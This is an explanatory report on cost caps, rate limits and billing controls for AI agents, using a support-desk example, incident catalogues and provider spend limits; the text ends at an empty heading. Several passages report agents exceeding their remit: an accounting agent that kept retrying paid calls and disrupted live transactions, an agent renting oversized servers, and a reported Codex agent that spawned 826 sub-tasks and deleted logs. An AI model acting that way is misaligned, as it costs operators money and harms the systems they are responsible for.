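# Budgets, rate limits and resource caps for AI agents

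## What an agent uses up, and what a cap can limit

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as a web search or a database query, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. Every step uses something up. The provider charges for the text the model processes, rented servers are billed by the hour, and a sent email can't be taken back. Budgets, rate limits and resource caps are numerical limits that operators set on spending and actions, such as two dollars per task, sixty requests a minute or a hundred outgoing emails a day.

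People have long capped their phone bills and cloud accounts. Caps matter more for agents because nobody approves each step and because the cost of a task tends to grow faster than its length.

A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the final answer or stop. The *harness* is the ordinary program around the model that sends it requests and carries out its tool calls. A *tool* is any function the harness offers, such as "search the help pages" or "send an email". Providers count and bill text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.

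The running example is a software company's support desk, which receives about 400 tickets a day. Its harness starts one run for each ticket. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the customer's account, searches the help pages and sets a priority. Then it either emails a reply or hands the ticket to a person.

### The loop, and why long runs cost so much

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is a first-hand account of the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool call.

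A *turn* is one pass through the agent's loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit for building agents on Claude models, gives the example of a request to fix some failing tests, which takes four turns. The agent runs the tests in the first turn, reads two files in the second, edits one and reruns the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth. A support ticket might take six turns.

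Resending the whole prompt with every request is the costly part. A model keeps nothing between requests, so each prompt has to include everything the model should take into account. Some providers will store the conversation on their own servers so that the harness doesn't have to transmit it, but it still counts toward the bill. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Billable State* that earlier tool results can enter later billable inputs wherever the history is stored.

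Their formula for the total follows directly. Let the first prompt hold P tokens and let each tool result add T tokens on average. The first call sends P, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and call number N sends P + (N − 1)T. Adding these up gives

cumulative input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

If the support agent has P = 5,000 (instructions, tool descriptions and the ticket) and T = 2,000 (an account record or a help article), a routine six-turn ticket uses 60,000 input tokens. A 50-turn run uses 250,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.7 million, and a 100-turn run uses 500,000 + 9,900,000 = 10.4 million. Doubling the turns from 50 to 100 nearly quadruples the tokens, and one 100-turn ticket uses as much input as about 173 routine ones. The formula leaves out the model's own output, which also joins the history, so real totals are higher. An attacker can raise them further by padding the tool results.

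If a harness keeps the prompt to a fixed size, total input grows linearly with the number of turns instead of quadratically. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the example of a conversation that adds 500 tokens a turn. Resending everything uses about 6 times as many input tokens as a fixed 4,000-token prompt over 100 turns, and about 13 times as many over 200. Many harnesses do something like this through *compaction*, which replaces the older history with a short summary. But they usually wait until the prompt is close to the model's maximum, which can be a million tokens for current models, so the total can still grow quadratically for many turns.

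### What caching changes

Providers reduce the cost of repeated input with *prompt caching*. When the start of a prompt exactly matches one the provider has just processed, the provider reuses the earlier work and charges much less for that part. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's strongest generally available model at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. At those prices, if every repeated token comes from the cache, the support agent's input costs the following:

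| Turns | Input tokens | Cost without caching | New text, at $8 | Cache reads, at $0.20 | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60,000 | $0.48 | $0.12 | $0.01 | $0.13 |
| 50 | 2.7 million | $21.60 | $0.82 | $0.52 | $1.34 |
| 100 | 10.4 million | $83.20 | $1.62 | $2.04 | $3.66 |
| 200 | 40.8 million | $326.40 | $3.22 | $8.08 | $11.30 |

Caching cuts the cost of the long runs by more than nine-tenths. The cache-read column still roughly quadruples each time the length of the run doubles, because the provider charges for every cached token on every call. Bolin writes, correctly, that cache hits make the computation linear instead of quadratic, but the bill does not become linear.

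The quadratic part of the cost takes longer to dominate when the discount on cache reads is larger. *Expensively quadratic*, by exe.dev, which makes a coding agent, analyzes a session that cost $12.93 when Anthropic's cache reads cost a tenth as much as fresh input. Cache reads made up half the cost when the conversation reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic later cut the charge for re-reading by 75%, in September 2026, and Fable 5.2's rate is a fortieth of its input price. For the support agent, that moves the point where re-reading costs more than new text from about turn 20 to about turn 80, which long runs still reach.

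Cache reads can make up most of an agent's bill. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) logged one developer's work with Claude over 28 days. The 31,901 requests averaged about 480,000 prompt tokens each, for a total of 15.3 billion input tokens and 20 million output tokens. The cache supplied 99.3% of the input, and even at half a dollar per million tokens, those reads came to about $7,600 of a bill of roughly $8,800. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that cache reads were also the largest cost when an older Claude model worked on 500 software repair tasks, in every phase from setup to the final checks.

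The discount is also easy to lose. A cache hit needs an exact match from the first token, so changing the list of tools or switching models mid-run makes the provider process the whole prompt again. A long enough pause has the same effect because caches expire. On turn 100, the support agent's prompt holds 203,000 tokens, which cost four cents to read from the cache and $1.62 to read fresh. If the agent waits too long for a person's approval, reading the prompt for its next step can cost about forty times as much.

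### The quantities a cap can count

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), which proposes formal resource limits for agents, lists tokens, calls to outside services, rounds of the loop, web searches, computing time and dollars. A run ends when any one of these is used up, even if the others remain. An operator also needs to add machines and effects on the world to the list, and each quantity misses some of what an agent uses or does.

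The operator ultimately pays in money, which also puts cheap and expensive models on one scale. But the figure a harness compares with the cap is usually an estimate. Anthropic's *Cost tracking* warns that the company's agent kit calculates dollars from a price table stored in the software, which can drift from the real bill when prices change or a new model comes out. Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for the spending cap in its agent tool, says that a model with no listed price adds nothing to the total, so a run on a privately hosted model can go on indefinitely under a fifty-cent cap. The tool prints a warning and lets the operator enter a price. The total may also omit charges from outside the model, such as a paid data service.

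A token cap needs no price table, and it suits a company that runs its own models and gets no bill per token. But the cap has to specify which tokens it counts. Docker adds up all input and output tokens over the run. The budgets in Anthropic's *Task budgets* count each token once, when the model generates it or first receives it. The 50-turn support run uses 2.7 million tokens by the first method and about 100,000 by the second, so a cap of one million tokens could stop the run well before its end under the first method and have no effect under the second. Both methods count a token priced at $40 per million the same as one priced at 20 cents per million.

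Turns are the easiest thing to count, which is probably why turn caps are so common. Ye and Tan surveyed eight widely used agent frameworks and found that all eight had a cap on rounds and a timeout, but none had a cost budget. A turn cap is good at catching an agent stuck in a loop. But turns vary greatly in size. The support agent sends 5,000 tokens in its first turn and 203,000 in its hundredth. Frameworks also differ in what they count. Anthropic's kit counts only turns in which the model calls a tool, while *ModelCallLimitMiddleware*, part of the popular open-source toolkit LangChain, counts calls to the model.

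One turn can also contain many tool calls. In *Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial, Avilla (2026) runs a market-research agent under a ten-cent cap, and the agent makes eleven tool calls in under fourteen seconds of activity. Counting tool calls catches that kind of fan-out and protects outside services that charge or throttle by the request. But a call that fetches one line counts the same as one that fetches a whole book. exe.dev argues that capping the size of tool results can backfire, because an agent that needs a whole file will read it in five pieces instead of one, which adds the cost of resending its history four more times.

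Time limits can catch problems that other limits miss, such as a tool that hangs, but only if the harness can interrupt the tool. Docker's harness can't, because it checks the clock only between turns. Docker also counts only the time agents spend working, so that a budget doesn't run out while the user is away. Time limits control spending only loosely. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, so ten minutes of work can cost up to five times as much as in the standard mode.

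The machines and storage an agent rents can remain after its run ends. If an agent rents a server at 9:00 and finishes its task at 9:10, the server continues to incur charges, and the run's token, turn and time counts won't include them. The operator has to cap the number of machines running at once, their size, how long each may run and how much data they hold.

The last category is effects on the world, such as emails sent, refunds issued and records changed. These have almost no relation to resource use. A 200-token reply from Fable 5.2 costs less than a cent, so an agent that emailed the same wrong answer to 400 customers would spend about three dollars generating the replies. A cap on calls to a particular tool, which LangChain also provides, works for limiting emails. It fails when one call can have many effects. A single database command can close 4,000 tickets, so a cap on that tool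 has to count tickets instead of calls.

### Scope, period and response

Two $2 caps can behave quite differently depending on whose spending counts toward them, when the total resets and what happens when it reaches $2.

| Control | Whose use it counts | When the count starts again | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's turn cap | the agent's main loop | with each run | the run ends with an error |
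| Docker's run-wide budget | every agent in the session | with each new session | the run ends at the next turn boundary |
| The session budget that Avilla demonstrates | every agent in the session | never, within a session | the session pauses until someone raises the cap |
| Anthropic's task budget | the model's work on one user message | with each new user message | nothing outside the model stops it |

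A cap can apply to a single action, a run, an agent or a whole account. This scope matters most when one agent starts others. Docker counts all the agents that share a budget against one total, reasoning that with separate budgets a run could multiply its limit by starting more agents. The support desk has the same problem across runs. A cap of $2 per run allows $800 on a normal day of 400 tickets, but $8,000 on a day when a misconfigured mail server turns its own bounce messages into 4,000 tickets, even though no run exceeds its limit. Avilla therefore describes the session budget as an addition to organisation-wide or daily limits, which have to be set separately.

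The period a cap covers matters because the count can reset in the middle of a conversation. Docker keeps its counters in the server's memory, so a restart sets them back to zero even when the agent resumes the same stored conversation. LangChain can instead save its count across all the runs in one conversation. With Anthropic's task budgets, a user who types "Continue" starts a new allowance.

People most often blur the difference in what happens when an agent reaches a limit. An *alert* is a message sent when spending passes a threshold. It stops nothing, so it helps only if someone reads it and acts in time. An *advisory budget* is a figure that the operator asks the model to respect but that no software outside the model enforces. Anthropic's task budgets work this way. The model receives a running countdown of the tokens left, which the documentation calls "a soft hint, not a hard cap",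 and it may run over when it is in the middle of something. A *hard limit* is a cap that software outside the model enforces by refusing further work. Spending usually still goes slightly over, because the harness checks between steps and the step under way has to finish. Avilla's ten-cent session stopped at twelve cents, and the extra two cents are its *overshoot*.

The support desk could use the same $2 figure in all three ways: as the threshold for an email to the team lead, as a line in the agent's instructions, or as a check in the harness that blocks the next request once a run reaches it. Only the check would still limit spending if the agent were confused and nobody was watching.

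None of these caps is on by default. Anthropic's agent kit doesn't limit turns or dollars unless the developer sets a limit, and Docker treats an unset limit as unlimited. In the system Avilla describes, an operator who starts a session without a budget cannot add one later.

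## How runs get out of control: the recorded incidents

Most runs that go far past their intended cost leave no public trace. Those that do usually appear as complaints on GitHub. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns from such complaints, across 21 open-source agent projects from 2023 to 2026.

### How Khan found and sorted the cases

Khan selected GitHub projects that had an agent-related tag, at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks), and either some kind of cost or token limit or a bug report whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' bug reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". The catalogue kept 110 of the 167 candidates, each of which gave a loss in dollars or tokens, described a specific mechanism, or contained a maintainer's admission of the problem. In 63 of these, a user reported an actual overrun. Another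 28 are maintainers' acknowledgements that a limit was missing or broken, 14 are requests for a budget feature, and 5 are mixed.

Khan did the first coding alone. A second rater, who hadn't seen the catalogue, then labelled each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's remark or a feature request. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 0.894. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

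kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how common each label was, chance alone would produce agreement of about 0.35, so kappa is (0.894 − 0.35) / 0.65, or 0.837, which is high. But the raters scored those four labels, not the grouping that gives the figure of 63. Khan also found that unfixed bugs and feature requests were the hardest to tell apart, so 63 could easily be a few too many or too few.

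Agreement on the mechanism behind each overrun was much lower, at 0.44. A run can retry a broken tool while its history grows, in a framework that has no budget feature, and careful raters may well disagree about which of these is the main cause. The raters agreed well only on hidden costs (0.78) and reasonably well on images (0.65), so the counts by mechanism are rough.

The catalogue shows that the same failures recur in independently built projects. It can't show how often they happen, because Khan searched for overruns and bug trackers don't record the runs that went well. LangChain and its sister projects account for 33 of the 110 entries, which may reflect their faults or just their popularity. Entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of people using agents rose too. To test the effect of the search words, Khan also checked 20 projects chosen by star ranking alone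 and found qualifying reports in 12 of them. That strengthens the case for recurrence, though only one person coded the sample, often from a title and a first comment.

Khan also observes that no one prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people rarely file bug reports about bills they never received. It is more telling that several of the bugs had already cost users money even though maintainers fixed them within two days of the report.

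### What the mechanisms look like in a log

The counts below are Khan's and cover all 110 entries. The last column gives the trace that each mechanism would normally leave.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | 12 | the same call and the same error, over and over |
| Cost not visible | 22 | 9 | blank or zero token counts, and a total below the provider's bill |
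| Growing context | 13 | 7 | input that climbs with every call while output stays flat |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 | stored data that grows much faster than the conversations |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 | an expensive run with no limit message anywhere |
| Fan-out to sub-agents | 11 | 6 | several agents that start against the same remaining budget |
| Settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 | an option in the code that never appears in the request |
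| Images and other media | 6 | 2 | a sudden jump in input when a file arrives |

A retry loop starts with an ordinary failure. The support agent looks up a customer, and the database returns an error because the customer number contains a stray character. The harness appends the error to the prompt, and the model sends almost the same request, which fails in the same way. Each attempt may cost only a few cents, so no single log line looks alarming, and the loop continues until something external stops it.

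A run can also get stuck repeating compaction rather than a tool call, as in both of the catalogue's entries for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This can happen when the new summary of the history and the files that the harness reloads are together big enough to trigger the next compaction. One user spent $235 in four days this way, and the thread for the other entry refers to at least ten more reports with the same pattern.

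A loop can also run without any errors. In September 2026 the software firm Relux Works published *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, an analysis of its own Codex logs. It describes a "goal mode" in which the harness restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn. When the agent has to wait for something, it keeps checking whether the thing is ready, and every check rereads a history of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Goal mode accounted for only 52 of 3,808 sessions but half of all input tokens. Suppose the support agent reaches turn 100 and then waits eight hours for an overnight job, checking every 30 seconds. At four cents to reread its prompt from the cache each time, the 960 checks would cost about $39.

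A harness can miss costs that the provider charges. Many harnesses receive a model's answer as a stream, with the token count in the last message. If the user or the harness cancels the stream early, that message may never arrive. The harness then records too little or nothing, while the provider may still bill for what the model produced. A dollar cap that relies on the harness's total will trip late or never. Docker's unpriced models have the same effect because they add nothing to the running total.

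When nothing limits the growth of an agent's context, the cost of a long run grows quadratically. Even if there is a limiter, it may check the context only once. Khan cites a report about Mastra, an agent framework, in which the token limiter didn't run on each pass through the loop. A 5,000-token prompt can pass such a check at the start, then grow to 200,000 tokens without being checked again. Context can also grow outside the main loop. Mastra has a second model that observes the run and takes notes on it, and in one report a single call to that observer used up to two million tokens. In DSPy, a toolkit that writes and tunes prompts automatically, the tuning step put training data into the prompts it was building, and in one case the prompts were 70% over the limit.

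Trimming old results is the obvious remedy, but an agent that has lost part of a tool's output may carry on as if it had read all of it. A maintainer of smolagents, another framework, said the project had decided against trimming because "that would introduce silent errors". Another report of growing context in smolagents stayed open for more than 13 months.

Storage can multiply in much the same way. If a harness saves a full copy of the conversation after every turn, a 100-turn support ticket stores about 10.4 million tokens of text, or about 42 megabytes at four bytes a token. A single copy of the finished conversation would take up less than one megabyte.

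A missing budget feature leaves nothing to stop an overrun, though it doesn't cause one by itself. A developer who wants to limit dollars finds only a turn limit and uses that instead. The run stays within the limit but costs ten times what the developer expected because the turns were large. Even where a limit exists, reaching it may break the run. When a user asked how OpenAI's agent toolkit could finish gracefully after hitting its turn limit, a maintainer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

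Fan-out, where an agent starts several sub-agents at once, can push a run over budget even though the code usually looks correct. Suppose a support run has a $2 budget and has spent $1.40 when the main agent starts three sub-agents, each with about 50 cents of work to do. Each sub-agent checks the budget before its first call, sees $1.40, and calculates a final total of $1.90. All three go ahead because none has recorded any spending yet, and the run ends at $2.90. With ten sub-agents it would end at $6.40, and every check would still have passed. This is a race condition, and in Khan's tests of enforcement methods it broke the cap in all 30 trials.

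The two smallest groups can be just as expensive. If a harness silently drops the setting that turns on caching, the 100-turn support ticket costs $83.20 instead of $3.66. A harness that pastes an image into the prompt as a long string of characters, instead of sending it as an image, can fill the prompt with one file. In one of Khan's cases, a single picture overflowed the model's context 31-fold.

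Real incidents often combine several of these. Between June 25 and June 30, 2026, Codex users saw their usage allowances shrink while they were doing nothing, and some lost a whole allowance to one message. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) that OpenAI at first suspected its anti-abuse system had flagged people by mistake. It then found that automatic code reviews ran too often, that the harness split tasks wrongly and created extra sub-tasks, and that failed jobs kept retrying in the background. The usage statistics were also wrong, partly because they assigned the reviews to a different model. OpenAI undid the changes and reset everyone's allowance twice in 48 hours. The users had started none of the extra work, and they lost access rather than money only because their allowances were fixed. Accounts that pay by the token would have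 kept being charged.

### The accounting agent

Most of the losses in Khan's catalogue are modest. The largest is about $2,150, which is most of the catalogue's total. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, reported a much larger case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) covered it in the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026) retells it more fully in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, on the blog of a small firm that runs its own agents.

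Mandiant describes an agent that reconciled anomalies in a global financial-services company's accounting ledger and had permission to read and write the internal billing databases directly. The agent came across a corrupted null value, which should have marked missing data, and called a formatting tool to deal with the record. When the tool failed, the agent kept trying corrections instead of stopping or passing the record to a person. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. Mandiant doesn't name the company, so Mandiant is the only source for this account.

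This was probably more than one agent retrying one call at a time. The calls averaged about $3.30 each, twice the cost of having the support agent reread a 200,000-token prompt with no cache, and they came at more than four a second. A single loop that waits for each answer could hardly run that fast with prompts of that size. Either many attempts ran in parallel or some of the calls went to an expensive service other than the model. It isn't clear from the published account which happened.

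Churchill argues that a limit on calls, checked before each one, would have ended the episode at around call 200, at a cost of about $670 based on the average price. This seems right about the bill, but 200 calls with write access to a billing database can still do plenty of harm to live transactions. Churchill's other recommendation addresses that harm more directly: the agent should only propose corrections, and a person or a second check should apply them.

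Other large reported figures are less reliable. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a Codex agent that turned one request to check a user interface into 826 parallel sub-tasks in July 2026. The story is unconfirmed, and the $78,000 is an estimate. An often-repeated story about a $47,000 loop that lasted eleven days is also unconfirmed, and appears mostly in posts by companies that sell cost controls.

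Some large bills have causes other than an agent calling its model too often. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reported that one agent rented oversized servers to scan a hobbyists' network and cost its operator $6,531 in a day. Thieves who steal the keys to a company's AI account have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026).

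### Overspending across a whole company

The biggest accidental bills seem to involve no runaway run. In June 2026 Databricks, which sells data and AI software, told Axios that some customers had accidentally spent tens of millions of dollars on AI in a single month. In Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls*, co-founder Patrick Wendell says these companies had previously spent little or nothing on AI, and that individual mistakes have cost millions. The figures are quite plausible, but they come from a vendor that named no customers and was launching a product to prevent such spending.

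Peng, Lin and Lee logged 28 days of one developer's work with Claude, which cost about $8,800. At that rate, a company with 1,200 developers would pay more than $10 million a month. Far fewer people could reach that total if they used agents heavily. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest agent users each use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day. That is more than $154,000 each over 22 working days, so 65 such users would pass $10 million. These are extreme users at a company that makes its own models, and the figure is the value of the tokens, not necessarily what they cost OpenAI.

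Spending can also get out of control without a loop. A company gives a coding agent to a few hundred people, the agent proves useful and its use spreads, some teams leave agents running overnight, and the finance department sees the total when the invoice arrives. Every run may be sensible and well under its own cap, so a log of any one run would look normal. The problem shows up only when somebody adds up the runs by person, team and month.

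Databricks' product does that adding up at a gateway, software that passes the company's requests to its various model providers. The gateway can enforce spending limits and suggest cheaper models for simple tasks. According to Axios, traditional cloud cost tools often flag overspending only after the money is spent. The gateway also monitors each employee's sessions, and a company could use the results to move inefficient users to a cheaper model or take away their access. Axios expects some employees to object. Wendell answers that cost control needs relatively little data about each person, and that staff mind more when their employer uses their activity to train AI.

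## Why alerts did not stop cloud bills

Cloud customers were getting surprise bills long before AI agents. A cloud provider rents out servers, storage and databases and charges by the hour, the gigabyte or the request. Anyone with an account can start a hundred servers as easily as one, and until recently customers usually relied on email alerts to protect them from doing so by accident.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has two billing alert tools. AWS Budgets sends customers a message when their charges approach or pass an amount they set. Cost Anomaly Detection estimates an account's normal spending and sends a message when charges jump. Both use billing data that AWS compiles hours after the customer has used the service. Budgets can also trigger an automatic action, such as blocking new servers, but according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, that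 action depends on the same delayed data.

### One alert, hour by hour

AWS updates its budget figures up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. Those figures can already be out of date when they appear, because the billing data that AWS's cost tools use can be up to 24 hours late.

Suppose the support desk's agent runs on AWS and gets stuck in a loop at 10 p.m. on a Monday. It spends $500 an hour, about the cost of six 100-turn tickets without caching. The month's charges stand at $1,500, and the team lead has set an alert at $2,000. With a reporting delay of 12 hours, the night might go like this:

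| Time | Event | Spent by the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 p.m. | The loop starts | $0 |
| 11 p.m. | The month's true total passes $2,000 | $500 |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | The loop's first charges reach the billing data | $6,000 |
| 6 p.m. | AWS updates the budget and sends the email | $10,000 |
| 8:30 p.m. | The team lead reads the email | $11,250 |
| 10 p.m. | The team lead finds the run and stops it | $12,000 |

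The loss is the spending rate multiplied by the total delay:

loss = rate × (reporting delay + wait for the next update + human response)

Here that is $500 × (12 + 8 + 4) = $12,000. A lower threshold would hardly help. At $1,600 instead of $2,000, the true total would pass the threshold 48 minutes earlier, but the email would still go out at 6 p.m. It would show about $5,500 for the month when the true total was $11,500, because the billing data would include the loop's charges only up to 6 a.m.

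A forgotten server that costs 50 cents an hour would add $12 to the bill over the same 24 hours, so an email the next day is soon enough. That email would come too late for an agent like the one in the Mandiant case, which spent about $50,000 in under an hour. Alerts on actions can arrive much sooner than alerts on spending, since AWS logs the creation of a server within minutes.

Even with faster data, a person still has to see an alert and act on it. In *URGENT*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes sleeping through three emails. The first, at 2:59 a.m., said that spending had reached 90% of a budget. The second, at 5:26, said it had reached 100%, and the third, at 7:12, said that Google had suspended the user's access. Nobody was using the app that night, and that Saturday's charges exceeded those for the rest of the month so far.

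### Alerts that missed the charges

An alert can also fail because the tool doesn't cover the relevant charges. Until August 2026, AWS Cost Anomaly Detection excluded other companies' products sold through AWS's marketplace. These included models from Anthropic and other companies on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for accessing AI models. A runaway agent could therefore run up any sum on a Claude model through Bedrock without triggering an anomaly alert. AWS stated the exclusion in its user guide and advised customers to use AWS Budgets for such charges instead, but a customer who thinks of Bedrock as an AWS service has little reason to check whether its models are billed as marketplace products.

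AWS extended the tool to other companies' models on Bedrock on August 19, 2026, with no setup required (AWS, 2026). This closes that gap but does not remove the delay. The tool also needs ten days of usage history before it can detect anomalies in a service that is new to the customer, where a mistake is quite likely.

Several alerts can fail together if they rely on the same data. The cloud consultancy beSharp describes such a case in *Your AWS Bill Is Not an Observability Tool*. After a switch to a new Bedrock endpoint, the usual token counts stayed empty and the charges reached the billing system all at once, about a week late. A budget alarm set at $100 went off when the total was already $56,000. A bug had inflated the bill, and because budget alarms, forecasts and anomaly detection all depended on AWS's own metering, none could warn about a fault in that metering. A separate count in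 the harness would at least have shown a discrepancy with the bill.

A cloud bill can far exceed a budget alert even when no agent is involved. *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend* describes a student's overnight job on Google Cloud, which trained a model on a couple's chat history. The student expected the job to fit within $300 of free credit and had set a £5 budget alert, but the bill was £11,550. At the average rate for those four hours, the job would have passed £5 in about six seconds.

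In September 2024, AWS had responded to fears of such bills by releasing Budget Controls for AWS, an add-on that sends an email at 80% of a budget and starts shutting down resources at 90%. At first it could act only on rented servers. AWS later added databases, but warns that storage, networking and other unsupported resources may keep incurring charges. The last 10% is meant as a cushion, but on a $2,000 budget that is $200, which the runaway support agent would spend in 24 minutes.

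### The case for only sending a message

Providers had reason to prefer alerts because stopping a service can do more damage than the bill. If a shop's website goes down on its busiest day because it reached a budget set months earlier, the lost sales may far exceed the hosting charges. Storage is also harder to turn off than a server, because a provider can end storage charges completely only by deleting the data.

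AWS's new spending limits illustrate this problem. When a project reaches its limit, AWS stops everything in it but keeps the data. If the customer does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the data. An optional setting that acts before the limit can remove model capacity the customer has reserved on Bedrock. If the customer has a custom model there, AWS also deletes the trained model, and the customer has to train it again.

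Automatic stops also depend on the accuracy of the figures that trigger them. In July 2026 a fault at AWS sent customers false billing alerts. *An AWS bug turned a 5-cent bill into $2.5 billion* (Toohey, 2026) describes a customer who normally paid about five cents a month for a single storage folder, untouched since 2023, and whose account showed charges of $2.5 billion. An automatic shutdown based on that figure would have taken healthy services offline.

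The software developer Simon Willison argues that these risks don't justify leaving customers without a cap. In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026), he proposes that services cut customers off at a set monthly figure unless they tick a box accepting responsibility for further charges. He expects most businesses and individuals to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. That is a guess, and it is probably truer of individuals and small firms than of a bank or an airline. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023), a piece about AWS, favors limits that customers choose to turn on, perhaps for a fixed time so that nobody forgets to remove one after an experiment.

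Much of the disagreement goes away if the limit covers only the agent. The support desk could put its agent in a separate project from the company's website and customer database. If that project reached its limit, people would have to answer the tickets for a while, which is unpleasant but much less harmful than an outage of the whole product. The case for a hard stop is strong in that setup, and the main remaining question is whether the provider offers one that works.

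### Who now offers a real stop

The rules in the table come from OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and the AWS guide to its project limits. All four limits reset each month.

| Limit | What it can cover | What happens when spending reaches it | How to resume before the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hard limit | an organisation or one project | requests return an error | raise or remove the limit |
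| Anthropic spend limit | an organisation or one workspace, a subdivision of it | requests return an error | raise or remove the limit |
| Google spend cap | one service in one project | Google blocks new use of the service | lift the cap by hand |
| AWS spend limit | one project | AWS stops the project's resources | raise the limit |

OpenAI's monthly spending limit stops requests only if the customer turns on a setting called "Enforce a hard limit". Even then, spending can go slightly over, because OpenAI's systems take time to register that the account has reached its limit. Customers can also set a hard monthly limit on a single API key, the password a program uses to call the service, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*.

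When OpenAI introduced monthly caps for projects, Willison (2024) welcomed them because they made it safe to publish a demo without risking bankruptcy. Later, users in a forum thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, found that the hard limits had disappeared. One recalled that the old limits usually stopped a project slightly above the set amount. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, dates their return to July 22, 2026. Baker, who writes for Torii, a seller of software for tracking company spending, suggests that sellers adjust such controls to suit their own billing interests. The dates don't establish a motive, but the changes give customers a reason to test a limit occasionally by setting it to a small amount.

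Anthropic imposes a monthly cap that depends on the customer's tier: $500 for Start, $1,000 for Build and $200,000 for Scale. Customers with custom arrangements have none. At 13 cents of input for each routine ticket, the support desk spends about $52 a day, or $1,560 a month, so it needs the Scale tier, whose cap is about 128 times its normal bill. A loop spending $500 an hour would take more than 16 days to reach that cap. The desk therefore needs to set a lower limit itself. The organisation's limit covers all usage, while a limit on the default workspace may not cover some of it, including the agents that Anthropic hosts for customers and some use of Claude Code.

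Google's final cost figures usually take up to a day, and sometimes longer, but its caps can take effect sooner. For some services, including its AI models, Google estimates the cost from list prices and blocks further use when the estimate passes the cap. IT Brief UK reports that Google intends to do this within minutes for AI services. For caps set in AI Studio, its tool for developers, Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay at about 10 minutes and makes users responsible for whatever they spend in that time. The runaway support agent would spend about $83 in 10 minutes, compared with $12,000 before the late email arrived. The estimate ignores discounts, so a customer who pays 20% below list price would reach a $1,000 cap after about $800 of real charges.

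When a spending cap is reached, Google Cloud lets requests that are already under way finish, and charges for them. The caps cover only its AI services and two services that run customers' code on demand, so customers still pay for servers and storage that are already running. If a customer lifts a cap to get an agent working again but doesn't raise the amount, the cap won't stop anything else until the next month.

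Users have reported much larger overshoots than 10 minutes would suggest. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a forum post from 2026, a customer says a project with a €600 monthly limit reached €1,006.55. Spending the extra €406.55 in 10 minutes would require a rate of about €2,400 an hour, which is possible when someone is abusing a leaked key. If the project spent more slowly, either the cap took more than 10 minutes to take effect or the customer had set something weaker than a cap.

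AWS announced its project limits on September 16, 2026, and has so far released them only to some customers. The lowest limit a customer can set is $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is greater, so a customer running many servers has to stop some before setting a low limit. AWS recommends the limits mainly for experiments and learning, and for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable.

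The optional early steps suit slow overspending. AWS can stop new resources from starting about 7 days before the project would reach its limit, pause idle ones at about 5 days and pause the most expensive ones at about 4. An agent that spends $2,000 in four hours is too fast for these steps. AWS does not say how quickly the final pause takes effect. It describes the limits as a type of AWS Budgets, so the customer should allow for some delay until tests show otherwise.

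AWS has a newer control for model use that may avoid billing data altogether. In *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, Kelly (2026) reports that Amazon Bedrock Gateway, announced on December 1, lets administrators set a dollar limit for each user and group, so researchers could have a higher limit than accountants. Kelly writes that administrators can block spending once someone reaches the limit, which could mean that a person has to act. But according to AWS's press release, *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能*, the gateway applies the budget before a request reaches the model. If so, there would be almost none of the delay that cost the support desk $12,000, at least for requests that go through the gateway.

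### The wallet that refilled itself

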